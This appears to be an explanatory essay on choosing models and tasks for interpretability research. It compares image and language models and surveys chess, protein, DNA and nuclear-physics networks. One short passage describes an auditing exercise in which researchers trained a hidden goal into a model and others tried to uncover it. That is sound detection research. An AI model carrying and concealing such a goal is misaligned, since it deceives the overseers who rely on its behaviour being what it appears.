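The autoencoder is smaller still, at about 84 million parameters, so GPT-3 is roughly 2,000 times as large. Even so, the autoencoder is useful. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, consists of 786,432 numbers. The autoencoder reduces these to 16,384, a 48th as many, and rebuilds the picture with little visible loss. The commenter thought it would be "a huge deal" to understand this network pretty well.

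The blog post also compares the models with the brain. Its author estimates that the visual cortex has the equivalent of at least 100 billion parameters, about 100 times as many as the best image models of the time. Even so, those models probably surpassed almost everyone's mental imagery. The large language models were closer in size to the brain's language areas, within about a factor of ten.

Models that produce text can be small too. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, has 1.6 billion parameters and transcribes speech almost flawlessly in many languages. GPT-3 may have been so large because people expected it to cover every subject that anyone might write about.

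### Why the image models were so small

One explanation in the post is that image models reuse their weights. A 5 by 5 convolutional filter can apply the same 25 weights at all 50,176 positions in a 224 by 224 pixel image. If each position needed its own copy, the filter would need about 1.25 million weights. The brain does need separate copies, because it can't slide one set of connections across the visual field.

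A reply in *The surprising parameter efficiency of vision models* argued more generally that a small set of weights can describe the physical world at the finest scale, because it follows the same rules everywhere. More abstract descriptions vary more from case to case, and language is the most abstract of all.

Weight sharing helps explain why image models are smaller than the visual cortex, but it is a weaker explanation for why they are smaller than language models, because language transformers also apply the same weights to every token. Someone in the discussion asked what weight sharing vision transformers have that language models lack, but the reply was mainly about brains.

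Another explanation is that a diffusion model runs its main network many times to make one picture, which might let a small network do the work of a larger one. Stable Diffusion, for example, runs its main network 50 times when it uses 50 steps. If so, the case for image models would be weaker, because a researcher would have to explain how the picture develops across the steps as well as what happens within each.

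But one participant replied that some diffusion methods already gave decent results in a single step. SDXL-Turbo, a later relative of Stable Diffusion, can produce a picture in one to four steps. It has 3.5 billion parameters, the same number as the slower model its developers derived it from. So running the model repeatedly probably isn't the main reason for image models' small size.

The post also raises the possibility that language models were wasteful and could be made 10 or 100 times smaller with better training. Its author thought a hundredfold reduction unlikely. One commenter guessed that most of a language model's parameters store trivia that contributes little to its general abilities.

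The comparison may also have been unfair. A picture of a forest can still look good with thousands of leaves in the wrong place, whereas one wrong digit ruins a calculation. Several people replied that the image models of 2023 couldn't count, handled specific instructions badly, and had a much narrower task than language models. But another person argued that language models did worse even on fairly pure language tasks, since GPT-4 struggled with rhyme and metre while much smaller image models could imitate Raphael or Picasso.

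Another reply linked to work on TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories for small children. Language models with fewer than 10 million parameters, about a hundredth the size of Stable Diffusion, can learn to write fluent stories of this kind, but few adults would find these models useful.

### The gap has narrowed

Since 2022, small language models have become much better, and developers have made image generators much larger. An early example of a better small model was phi-1, from 2023, which has 1.3 billion parameters. According to *textbooks are all you need*, a critical blog post about it, phi-1 did better at a programming test than models ten times its size. Its developers had trained it on carefully chosen code and on artificial textbooks.

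The change is clearest when models are compared on the same test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing gives 25%, GPT-3 scored about 44%. The smallest base model in Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, released in 2025, scored about 53% with 0.6 billion parameters. It is nearly 300 times smaller than GPT-3 and also smaller than Stable Diffusion.

Exam scores are a limited measure, because newer training data contains far more exam-like material and a model of this size can store far fewer facts than GPT-3. But language models no longer need to be larger than useful image models to answer exam questions as well as GPT-3 did.

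Open image generators have since grown. Of two released in late 2025, Z-Image Turbo has 6 billion parameters and Flux.2 has 32 billion. Each also uses a separate language model to read the user's description. This language model has about 4 billion parameters in Z-Image and about 24 billion in Flux.2, compared with roughly 0.12 billion for the text encoder in the original Stable Diffusion. Explaining how Flux.2 follows a complicated instruction therefore also requires interpreting a fairly large language model.

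The extra size may not help much. In one informal test, Z-Image Turbo scored 4 out of 15 and the larger Flux.2 scored 5, a difference too small to show much either way. Another user objected that such tests miss much of what the larger models can do, such as working from computer-generated reference images.

The models in this table are examples, not the smallest possible ones. Some are much older than others, and newer training methods might allow smaller models to do the same tasks.

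| Task | Model that does it | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Name the main object in a photograph | GoogLeNet (2014) | 7 million |
| Write simple stories for small children | TinyStories models (2023) | under 10 million |
| Compress and rebuild a photograph | Stable Diffusion's autoencoder (2022) | about 84 million |
| Match GPT-3 on MMLU | Qwen-3 0.6B (2025) | 0.6 billion |
| Draw a picture from a description | Stable Diffusion (2022) | 0.9 billion |
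| Write short computer programs | phi-1 (2023) | 1.3 billion |
| Draw a picture to the standard of late 2025 | Z-Image Turbo (2025) | 6 billion, plus a 4-billion language model |

The size a model needs to be useful now varies more within each kind of data than between the two. Image models keep a clear size advantage on narrow visual tasks that people need done, such as sorting photographs. For drawing pictures from descriptions, the advantage depends on whether one compares the image generator with a small language model that passes exams or with the best assistants. Developers rarely disclose the sizes of the best assistants, but the largest open language models are far bigger than Flux.2.

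How large a model must be to analyse pictures also depends on the task. In *When Do We Not Need Larger Vision Models?* (2024), Shi, Wu and colleagues ran a small vision transformer on each picture at several scales and combined the results. This could outperform a much larger model on tasks including classification, depth estimation and controlling robots. But Fan (2025), in *Scaling Language Free Visual Representation Learning*, reports new gains from going beyond a billion parameters. Fan judged vision models mainly by how well they helped a language model answer questions about pictures, which is a broader test.

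### When people know the correct output

The commenter's point about correct outputs doesn't depend on size. When a language model continues "The Colosseum is in", people can tell that "Rome" is a good answer, but not whether its probability should be 60% or 45%, because "Italy", "the" and "central" are also possible. If a researcher removes a component and the probability of "Rome" falls from 60% to 57%, nobody knows whether the model got slightly better or worse on that sentence. The commenter thought researchers therefore make only rough judgments ("this makes the right word more likely") and ignore the finer detail of what a model does.

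An image autoencoder should reproduce its input, so a researcher can calculate the exact error at every pixel by subtracting the correct value from the model's value. If removing a component makes all the reds slightly too dark, the error at each red pixel shows by how much.

Stable Diffusion's autoencoder compresses a picture into one 48th as many numbers, so it must lose some detail. The perfect output would be an exact copy of the picture, but people don't know the best output the model could achieve. Whether it should lose the texture of grass or the small print on a sign depends on how its developers weighted different errors in training. So a researcher who finds blurred print can't tell from the error alone whether it is a failure or a sensible tradeoff.

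Picture generators don't really share the advantage. In training, a diffusion model receives a picture with noise added and has to predict the noise. The developers know exactly what noise they added, but many different clean pictures could have produced the same noisy one. For a squared-error loss, the best prediction is the average over all of them:

best prediction = E[noise | noisy picture]

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5 after noise is added. It is equally likely to have been 0.2 with noise of +0.3 or 0.8 with noise of −0.3. The best prediction of the noise is the average, 0, even though the noise was not 0 in either case. Calculating this average for a real picture would require knowing how common every possible picture is. Similarly, researchers training a language model know which word came next in the text, but not what probability the model should have given it.

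The commenter's other example was networks that store a single scene. *Neural Radiance Fields (NeRF)* describes the best-known kind. The network takes five numbers, three for a point in space and two for a viewing direction, and returns the colour and density at that point:

(x, y, z, θ, φ) → (red, green, blue, density)

A program draws the scene by following a line from the camera through each pixel and adding up the colours along it, giving more weight to dense points. Developers train the network on a few dozen photographs taken from known positions, and it can then show the scene from new angles.

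If the photographs come from a computer-generated scene, a researcher can look up what is at any point and compare it with the network's output. The scene can be as complicated as the researcher likes, which makes it a much richer test than modular addition. But photographs show only surfaces, so the network can't learn from them what is inside a solid wall, even though the 3D model specifies it.

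A more serious limitation is that such a network learns only one scene, so it may memorise where the brown points are without representing "chair" in a way that would apply to other chairs. If memorising makes networks messy, as Olah suspected, these networks could be especially hard to interpret despite their small size and known outputs.

Knowing the correct output also doesn't reveal how a network computes it. Nanda and colleagues knew every correct answer in modular addition, but they still had to discover that the network used angles on a circle. Knowing the answers made it easier to check their explanation. Language researchers can get the same benefit by choosing tasks with one right answer, such as closing a quotation mark in code, or by training autoencoders on text. As the commenter acknowledged, the advantage of images is mainly that some useful image models already have known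 correct outputs, so researchers don't have to build artificial ones.

### Concepts without names

The commenter suspected that language holds interpretability back because it seems so transparent. Researchers usually start from a familiar concept and look for the circuit that handles it. For example, they asked how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object of a sentence, a category from school grammar, rather than a "frobnoloid", the commenter's made-up word for something that helps a model predict text but that people have no term for.

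Sparse autoencoders don't require researchers to choose a concept in advance, but researchers may still call a feature interpretable only when it matches a concept they already have. Features that don't match then look like failures of the method or oddities of the model. The commenter expected these unfamiliar features to account for much of language models' advantage over older programs.

Existing words are more obviously inadequate with images. Painters, photographers and lighting experts each have some vocabulary, but the commenter expected these to cover only a small part of what image generators can do. When looking at generated pictures, the commenter kept seeing clear signs of abilities that they couldn't name. This is less of a problem with classifiers, since their developers chose categories with familiar names.

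Some evidence supports this, such as the hard-to-describe features that Kim's team found in vision transformers. Even patches with obvious content can have several suitable names. Joseph gives the example of a yellow patch on a goldfinch, which a model might represent as "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal".

In reply to the commenter, Joseph went further and suggested that language may be the special case. People developed language to divide the world into convenient pieces, so a model trained on text starts from data that people have already organised. Future systems might have senses that no human language describes well, much as bees see ultraviolet light and turtles navigate by magnetic fields. Joseph thought methods for understanding such systems would have to work without ready-made words.

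Joseph also pointed out that a model such as DINO, which learns from pictures without labels, may be freer of human biases than CLIP but harder to understand. This could be useful or dangerous, depending on the purpose. In later ratings by Colin's team, people did worst on the features of DINOv2, which is consistent with such models being harder to understand.

This argument gives a reason to study image models even if they are harder to interpret, because they would expose weaknesses in researchers' methods sooner. It doesn't show that image models are easier to interpret. From the same evidence about nameless features, a researcher who wants quick results could choose language models, while one who wants to find those weaknesses could choose image models.

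### Would the lessons carry over to text?

Interpretability methods moved first from InceptionV1 to language models and more recently back to images. In one of Joseph's experiments, patching the activation of a single attention head changed a vision transformer's answer from "tabby cat" to "Border collie". In another, Joseph applied the model's final classifier to each patch of a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet. The classifier labeled the cat patches as cat and the toilet patches as toilet, even though the model had only been trained to give one label for a whole picture.

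Some findings about language models can't carry over to vision models unchanged. A language model's attention is limited to earlier tokens, whereas each patch in a standard vision transformer can attend to every other patch. Induction heads rely on what came after an earlier token, and the patches of an image have no obvious order. Joseph therefore expected any equivalent in vision to look different.

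Joseph started with vision transformers because they are so similar to language models, and expected diffusion models to require "a larger conceptual leap" because they remove noise step by step. This complicates the commenter's case for generators and autoencoders, which rests partly on their convenience, because the image models that are easiest to study with existing methods are not the ones the commenter recommends most strongly.

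Moving to models large enough to be useful has turned out to be manageable, at least for finding features. Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* describes a sparse autoencoder for SDXL-Turbo and a tool that lets people create and edit pictures by changing the model's activations directly. Users can see immediately whether a feature does what its label suggests. This is good evidence that the features affect the output, but such a tool can work well without anyone knowing how the model computes them.

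Nobody seems to have adequately tested whether methods developed on image models carry over to language models. A good test would develop a new method on an image autoencoder, where researchers can measure the method's errors exactly, and then apply it to a small language model. Starting with images would have been worthwhile if the method found mechanisms in the language model that methods developed on text had missed.

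### Wentworth's argument from the physical world

In *The Plan − 2024 Update*, Wentworth favours image models for a different reason. He wants to learn what kinds of patterns in the world a network represents, such as trees, people or painted rocks. He argues that researchers can't say much about a network's representations until they know what kinds of patterns there are to represent. He considers text a poor starting point because the people who wrote it have already turned the world into symbols.

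Wentworth explained this in the comments with the words "human" and "dog". A researcher who studies a language model might find a statistical relationship between these words, but would still face the complicated question of what it reveals about real people and dogs. In an image generator, a relationship between the human and dog parts of a picture gives more direct information about the world, such as where dogs tend to stand relative to people. The researcher also has to work up from simpler patterns, which Wentworth considers worth understanding in themselves.

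In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and a colleague spent three to four months trying to put his approach into practice with an image editor based on a standard image generator. They wanted to find and edit "natural latents", Wentworth's mathematical account of concepts that different observers should arrive at independently. Roughly, a natural latent is something that an observer can infer from any of several parts of a system and that explains what those parts have in common. For example, an observer can tell a Dalmatian's breed from either its head or its back, and the breed explains why both have spots.

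They hoped that editing such variables would feel like making natural changes to things in the picture. The editor "did not work very well", and he wrote that they also learned little from the attempt. He called the project a pretty major mistake.

This is only weak evidence against studying image models. The two deliberately tried the quickest and crudest approach at every step, and they were testing a particular theory. They also set a high standard, which was to be able to move one person's head, not just anything in the picture. Wentworth said an earlier experiment on a small network for handwritten digits had gone about equally well, but he had expected less of it.

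The failure counts against the hope that image models provide quick feedback. A picture shows at once that an edit has gone wrong, but not whether the theory was wrong, the method was too crude or the generator lacked the variable they were looking for. Goodfire's tool suggests that image generators contain at least some editable concepts, though its sparse autoencoder doesn't use Wentworth's theory. Wentworth did not give up on image generators, and by the end of 2024 he was working on another project with one.

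### Is text cleaner, or does the kind of data hardly matter?

Readers of Wentworth's post disagreed with him in two ways. One reader argued that images are far messier than text. A photograph is a grid of pixels that depends on the camera's angle and the lighting, while the word "chair" already corresponds to a concept people use. People rarely reason about the exact arrangement of pixels or atoms. This reader saw it as an advantage that text comes with much of the processing already done.

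The reply was that this processing is one of the main things to understand. A language model receives "chair" as a token, so a researcher can't use it to learn how a system gets from raw experience to the concept of a chair. Another reader made a similar point about nouns, saying that many of the simplest concepts are already built into the tokens, so there is nothing interesting left to find.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Text is useful for studying how a model combines familiar concepts, because researchers don't have to locate the concepts first, but it hides most of the process by which a model forms concepts from sensory data. Photographs reflect people's choices about what to photograph and how to frame it, so they aren't raw data about the world either. Stable Diffusion learned from captions as well as images, so human language shaped its concepts too.

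Language models may also represent more of the physical world than the argument suggests. Templeton's team found features in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond both to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it. Researchers can therefore study the connection between words and things inside a model that people use as an assistant. Because Claude also handles pictures, the finding isn't evidence of what a model could learn from text alone.

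The other objection was that the choice of data hardly matters for most current questions, such as why networks become modular, how they correct errors in their activations, and what their training methods prevent them from learning. The reader who objected expected similar answers for images and text. An artificial dataset might produce unusual networks, but photographs and internet text both reflect the structure of the real world.

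Wentworth answered that these questions are only about the network's internals. He said that to judge whether an AI system is dangerous, people need to know how its internal states relate to things outside it, and he blamed the focus on language models for making this knowledge seem so far off. His critic had agreed that images might suit that problem better, but thought researchers could make progress on other important problems first.

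The evidence on features and circuits only partly supports the idea that the same general laws apply to image and language models. Sparse autoencoders find recognisable features in both, but tiny image models seem much harder to interpret than tiny language models. Even if the same laws do apply, differences in the data change the results enough to affect which model to study.

### Should one domain come first?

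Joseph had called it crucial to develop interpretability for images and other data, because advanced AI systems would handle more than text. Another commenter on the post questioned this, using fusion power as a comparison. Many countries will eventually need fusion plants, the commenter argued, but it would be odd to insist on studying how to build them outside the United States before anyone has built a working one. In the commenter's view, mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything useful in any domain, and the main problem was to show that it could.

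The commenter did think work on images was a reasonable way to diversify research, but wanted people to check that images posed no special obstacles. Someone from the project mostly agreed and promised to keep this in mind when presenting it. In another reply, someone argued that the aim was to understand models, not to achieve practical results, and said that researchers had already made progress by explaining how language models learn from examples in a prompt. The original commenter and at least one other person doubted that researchers had explained this. The commenter also argued that if interpretability methods are supposed to detect or remove dangerous behaviour one day, they should already beat other methods on similar, smaller problems.

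The project went ahead, and by 2025 Joseph and colleagues had turned Prisma into a toolkit for both images and video. The claim that nothing useful had come of mechanistic interpretability is also harder to defend now. Kim's team used features to find and remove misleading cues from an image classifier, and Anthropic has tried using attribution graphs to help assess the alignment of a large language model.

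The fusion analogy implies that researchers should get their methods working somewhere first, and it makes sense to start where that is easiest. The analogy therefore doesn't favour language models, even if the commenter was right about the state of the field in 2024. Image classifiers are a good candidate because Kim's study needed only modest computing power.

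## Small models that excel in chess, biology and physics

Some of the most capable small networks work on chess, biology or physics rather than photographs or everyday text. Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built on a neural network, uses one with 109 million parameters, about as many as GPT-2 small. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that Leela's network reached a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess without searching through any moves, though GPT-2 small is little use as an assistant. Researchers have also looked inside networks trained on proteins, DNA and atomic nuclei. Experts in all these fields have spent decades recording right answers, and researchers can check their explanations of a network against them.

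### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. Judging by its published design, its neural network has roughly 23 million parameters, and the program combines this network with a search through possible moves. Earlier work had found many familiar human concepts in the network. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that people don't already use.

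They treated a concept as a direction v in the network's activations, and searched for the sparsest direction that fits a set of examples:

minimise Σᵢ|vᵢ| subject to v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

Here z⁺ is the activation along a line of play that AlphaZero's search prefers, and z⁻ is the activation along a worse line. A direction that separates the two in many positions may represent the reason for choosing the better line. The team kept a direction only if another AI agent could learn the concept it represents from example positions, and if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but not in human games.

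Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, then each tried puzzles based on three or four of these concepts. After studying AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, they attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42%, and 38% to 44%.

Each percentage comes from only 12 or 16 puzzles, so the last grandmaster's gain amounts to one puzzle. Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. The improvement is probably more than luck, but the study had no control group, and the final puzzles may have been easier.

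In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn advance that weakened the opponent's position, then retreated it to that square. This grandmaster matched AlphaZero's play in none of the first four puzzles on the concept and two of the last four. Another concept is playing for space despite having less material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one such puzzle before the lesson and missed it in another afterwards.

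Olah guessed that a superhuman Go program would contain crisp but alien concepts. The chess results suggest that experts can partly learn some unfamiliar concepts from a few examples. But the experts were some of the best players in the world, and they learned which moves to choose, not how the network computes them.

### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Leela's network could choose good moves by combining many rules of thumb, or by looking ahead to the moves that could follow. The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine what it stores at each square. Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version doesn't. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate. If Leela looks ahead, the information it stores at the square where the rook will land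 should affect its choice of the knight move.

The team tested this with activation patching. They made a small change to each position, such as adding a piece, that greatly affected Leela's output but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (the rook's move in the example) had an average effect equivalent to cutting the right move's probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the squares with no obvious role had an effect equivalent to cutting it from 50% to 37%.

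One attention head often carries information from that square back to the landing square of the first move. Setting one number in its attention pattern to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe could also predict the best move two turns ahead from the activations with 92% accuracy.

Jenner's team calls this a first step towards understanding the mechanism. They don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they aren't sure why the square of the opponent's reply matters less. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, though this behaviour varied greatly between positions.

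The look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found the top move at each layer of the same network by switching off the later layers. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the right move was the top move at a middle layer but not in the final output. Look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles. In 97% of them, the network gave higher winning chances after the right move than after the move it chose.

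The late layers favour safer play, and 87% of the lost solutions involve a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the activations away from safety, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. Predictions of Leela's moves based on the look-ahead mechanism alone would have been wrong for all of these puzzles. The failures were easy to recognise because the puzzles have one clearly winning move, and nearly half end in checkmate.

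### Features in protein models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, so a transformer can process it like a text with a very small vocabulary. ESM-2, a family of protein language models, learns by filling in hidden amino acids. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained sparse autoencoders on the version with 8 million parameters and compared the features with Swiss-Prot, a database that marks things like binding sites on proteins. They counted a feature as a match if this score was above 0.5:

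F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the feature's activations that fall inside the marked regions. Recall is the share of marked regions where the feature activates at least once. The threshold is fairly lenient, since a feature with a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 0.7 would pass even though most of its activations fall outside the marked regions.

Up to 2,548 features per layer matched a known concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. These counts exaggerate the difference because each layer has 10,240 features and only 320 neurons, so the shares are about 25% and 14%. The features covered 143 of the 433 concepts tested and the neurons covered 15, which is a more informative comparison. When the researchers shuffled the model's weights, no features matched biological concepts, so the matches depend on what the model learned.

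The first studies of ESM-2's features covered only its smaller versions. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extended this work to the 3-billion-parameter version, which the program ESMFold uses to predict protein shapes.

ESMC, a newer family of protein models, would allow a fair comparison of model sizes. Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders* offers dictionaries with the same number of entries, and the same number active at once, for models with 300 million, 600 million and 6 billion parameters. Researchers could score all three dictionaries against Swiss-Prot's annotations without asking a language model to judge explanations.

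Some features have revealed gaps in the Swiss-Prot database. One activates on a short pattern called a Nudix box, and Simon and Zou found that it activated strongly on a protein with no Nudix box label in Swiss-Prot. Another database confirmed that the protein contains the pattern, so the feature had exposed a missing label but not a new biological fact. A different feature suggested that some bacterial enzymes have unlabeled binding sites, which would need further validation.

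Work from 2026 connects features to laboratory measurements. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* found that proteins lose more function in experiments when a mutation silences a feature at more positions. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* studied what makes nanobodies, a kind of small antibody, stable when heated. Its features corresponded to known causes of this stability and to some amino acids that nobody had described as stabilising.

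Those amino acids come closer to new biology than any other finding in this section, but they are still only candidates. Gujral, who worked on another protein study, told MIT News in August 2025 that people could learn new biology from opening up models "at some point when the models get a lot more powerful".

### A test of Evo 2's virus feature

According to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), Evo 2 has versions with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA. It is therefore not a small model. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes features from one layer of the 7-billion-parameter version. Some mark the parts of DNA that code for proteins, and others match the shapes those proteins fold into. One marks prophages, which are viral DNA inside a bacterium's genome.

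*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested the prophage feature on 80 bacterial genomes. The feature marked prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or activated outside prophages. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.636. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and the best standard tool scored about 0.79. The label "prophage" therefore describes the feature only roughly, which a few well-chosen examples would not have revealed.

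The test also shows that this task doesn't require such a large model. ProkBERT-mini, which has 110 million parameters and was trained on carefully selected microbial DNA, scored 0.658. It is more than 60 times smaller than the Evo 2 model in the test, so it may be a better choice for studying how a network recognises viral DNA.

### A network trained on atomic nuclei

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, trained small research networks on data about 3,363 atomic nuclei. The input is a nucleus's number of protons, Z, and neutrons, N. The main output is its binding energy, the energy it would take to pull the nucleus apart. Physicists have had a fairly accurate formula for this since 1935:

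E = a₁A − a₂A^(2/3) − a₃(Z² − Z)/A^(1/3) − a₄(N − Z)²/A + δ(N, Z)

A is the total number of particles, N + Z. The first term adds binding energy for each particle. The next three subtract energy because particles at the surface have fewer neighbours, protons repel each other, and unequal numbers of protons and neutrons make a nucleus less stable. The last term depends on whether Z and N are even or odd, because particles of the same kind form pairs.

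The network represents values of Z and N as points along a helix. Stretching the helix shifted the predictions by a constant amount, much as changing the first term would. Widening it had an effect like that of a larger a₄. Even and odd numbers also lay apart, as the pairing term would suggest.

Just before the output, one pattern resembled the formula's first term and another its pairing term. A third, which looked like a staircase, matched a correction that isn't in the formula. The correction comes from the nuclear shell model, a more advanced theory in which certain "magic" numbers of protons or neutrons make a nucleus especially stable.

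The team found these matches by comparing the network's patterns with terms from existing theories, so this method could only recover known physics. With many patterns and several terms to compare, some pairs might also look alike by chance. The helix experiments are stronger evidence because they changed the network's predictions. Networks that kept the numbers in better order also predicted unseen nuclei more accurately, although all the networks fitted their training data very well.

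Kitouni and colleagues report that the network predicts more precisely than the shell model, so it has learned corrections that the theory lacks. They had not yet decoded these corrections, but they used a program to fit a new formula to the network's activations. The new formula was more accurate than the 1935 formula but harder to interpret.

### Checking, naming and carrying over

Chess offers the most reliable ground truth, an independent record of the right answer. The rules determine whether a move gives checkmate, and programmers know what look-ahead involves because they have written chess engines that do it. Biological databases are less complete. Lindsey and Pershing's team reviewed 305 regions that genome models had flagged outside the known prophages and found that 22 were likely prophages missing from the published record. In physics, the formula is only approximate, but researchers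 can also compare predictions with measured energies.

Text has some ground truth too, such as the list of London boroughs that Templeton's team used to check Claude's features. In expert domains, such records cover much more of what the model does. But a match with a database only shows what a feature responds to, not whether the model uses it. To test that, Simon and Zou strengthened a feature that responds when glycine, an amino acid, recurs at every third position. The model then gave glycine a higher probability three positions further along.

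Experts have many useful words for these concepts, but a researcher may need an expert's help to use them. Swiss-Prot labels cover fewer than 20% of the features in the small ESM-2. Simon and Zou had a Claude model describe 1,200 features, then use the descriptions to predict how strongly new proteins would activate each feature. The median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72. Claude also received database information about the new proteins, so this correlation doesn't measure the quality of the descriptions alone. AlphaZero's new concepts had no names, so the grandmasters learned them from examples.

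The best evidence that findings carry over to other models comes from proteins. *Structure tokens sharpen the feature vocabulary of protein language models* compared the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 with ESM-3, a 1.4-billion-parameter model that also handles protein structures. It found that 78% of features converged between the two models, compared with 14% expected by chance. In physics, networks trained on energies calculated from the formula formed a spiral similar to the one in networks trained on real data. However, Kitouni's team notes that large changes to a network's design can lead to different algorithms.

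The chess evidence is narrower because Jenner's and Sandmann's teams studied the same network. Other researchers have found planning in networks that play Sokoban, a box-pushing game. None of these studies tests whether a mechanism found in chess, proteins or nuclei also exists in a language model. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that other models may also compute a correct answer internally and then output something else. Researchers could look for this in language models by reading the model's preferred answer at each layer on problems with one right answer, such as arithmetic.

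## Choosing which model and task to study

No size or kind of model is easiest to study for every purpose, so a researcher should decide what question to answer before choosing a model. Someone who picks the model first may end up with a question they can't answer by studying it.

### From a question to a model

The question "How do language models plan?" is too broad to guide the choice of model and task. A better question is "Does the model choose between 'a' and 'an' by working out the next noun?", because it specifies a behaviour to study and a result that would count against the idea.

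The researcher should also decide whether the project is meant to produce a new method, which has to beat simpler ones, or a new explanation, which has to predict something. Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues that when a model is very different from future systems, most discoveries about it aren't directly useful for safety, but they can show which methods work.

The next step is to find the smallest model that shows the behaviour reliably, mainly because smaller models take less compute to study. Patching every component of a model takes one run per component, and the arithmetic in each run grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. GPT-2 small has 156 components, counting each attention head and feed-forward layer as one, and about 124 million parameters. Chinchilla has 5,200 components and 70 billion parameters. The same experiment on Chinchilla therefore needs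 33 times as many runs, each with about 560 times as much arithmetic, for a total of nearly 19,000 times as much.

The smallest suitable model may still be large. In the Qwen-3 family, the two smallest models that Hanna and Ameisen tested always chose "a", so a study of how a model gets "an" right has to use a bigger one.

Checking that a model can do the task before analyzing it can prevent wasted work. The test needs equal numbers of both answers, because if 90 of 100 sentences require "a", a model that always says "a" scores 90% without any planning. It also needs enough sentences. A model that gets 12 out of 20 right may well be guessing, since guessing does at least that well about a quarter of the time. Guessing gets at least 60 out of 100, the same percentage, only about 3% of the time. Even a model that beats guessing may have too weak a preference to study, as with the Pythia models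 that barely preferred the right name.

Researchers should also look for prompts on which the model fails, because they can easily invent an elaborate explanation for a simple behaviour. A model that completes "John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a drink to" with "Mary" might just be outputting the second name in the prompt. If so, swapping the names in the first sentence would make it answer "John".

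The researcher then needs a way to recognise a correct explanation. Chess puzzles and image autoencoders have known right answers, and in other cases researchers can sometimes create one. In one exercise that Google DeepMind's team cites, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others who didn't know the goal tried to find it. The test was imperfect because the searchers also received a dataset containing some of the suspicious training documents, which a good text search could find.

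Predicting behaviour is another good check. The team considers it weak evidence when a sparse autoencoder feature has some causal effect and its top examples look right. They find it more convincing when changing the feature alters the model's behaviour in a way they predicted.

The last step is to test the finding on another model. The simplest test uses a model with the same design but a different random seed, which sets the initial weights. Trott did this in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) for heads that attend to the previous token, using Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. Among models of the same size, the heads developed in very similar ways whatever the seed. They also developed similarly across sizes, though the timing differed slightly.

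Other findings may not carry over as well. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measured how similar different language models' activations are, on a scale where 1 means the same structure. The score was 0.875 in the layers before the models settle on an answer and 0.274 in the layers after. The paper infers that findings about how models process input should hold across architectures, while findings about reasoning in late layers probably won't. Models with similar activations could still compute different things, but the result suggests that researchers should state in advance which parts of an explanation they expect to find in other models.

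Checking a second model may require less computation in the future. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) describes a method that uses a circuit in one language model to predict the corresponding circuit in another, without a full search of the second model. According to the paper, most circuit studies still use models with around 8 billion parameters or fewer.

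Good evidence supports the competence check and the test on a second model, because studies without them have produced misleading results. The advice to use the smallest reliable model is partly a judgement. A smaller model saves computing power, but nobody has shown that the smallest model with a behaviour also has the clearest mechanism for it.

### Where different researchers would start

In 2022, Nanda published a long list of open problems for people new to the field and recommended toy language models for many of them. He had trained 12 of these models, with one to four layers. People can read both their input and their output, and there is little room for complicated processing in between. In a one-layer model, each neuron adds directly to the scores of the possible next tokens, so a researcher can read its effect from the weights.

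Nanda's best example was the induction head. He and his colleagues had found induction heads in two-layer models without feed-forward layers, and then in every larger model they examined. Knowing about them later helped researchers work out the name-picking circuit in GPT-2 small. Nanda guessed that enough lessons from toy models carry over to make these models worth a lot of exploration, as long as people carefully test whether each lesson does. He acknowledged that some techniques work well on toy models and less well on real ones.

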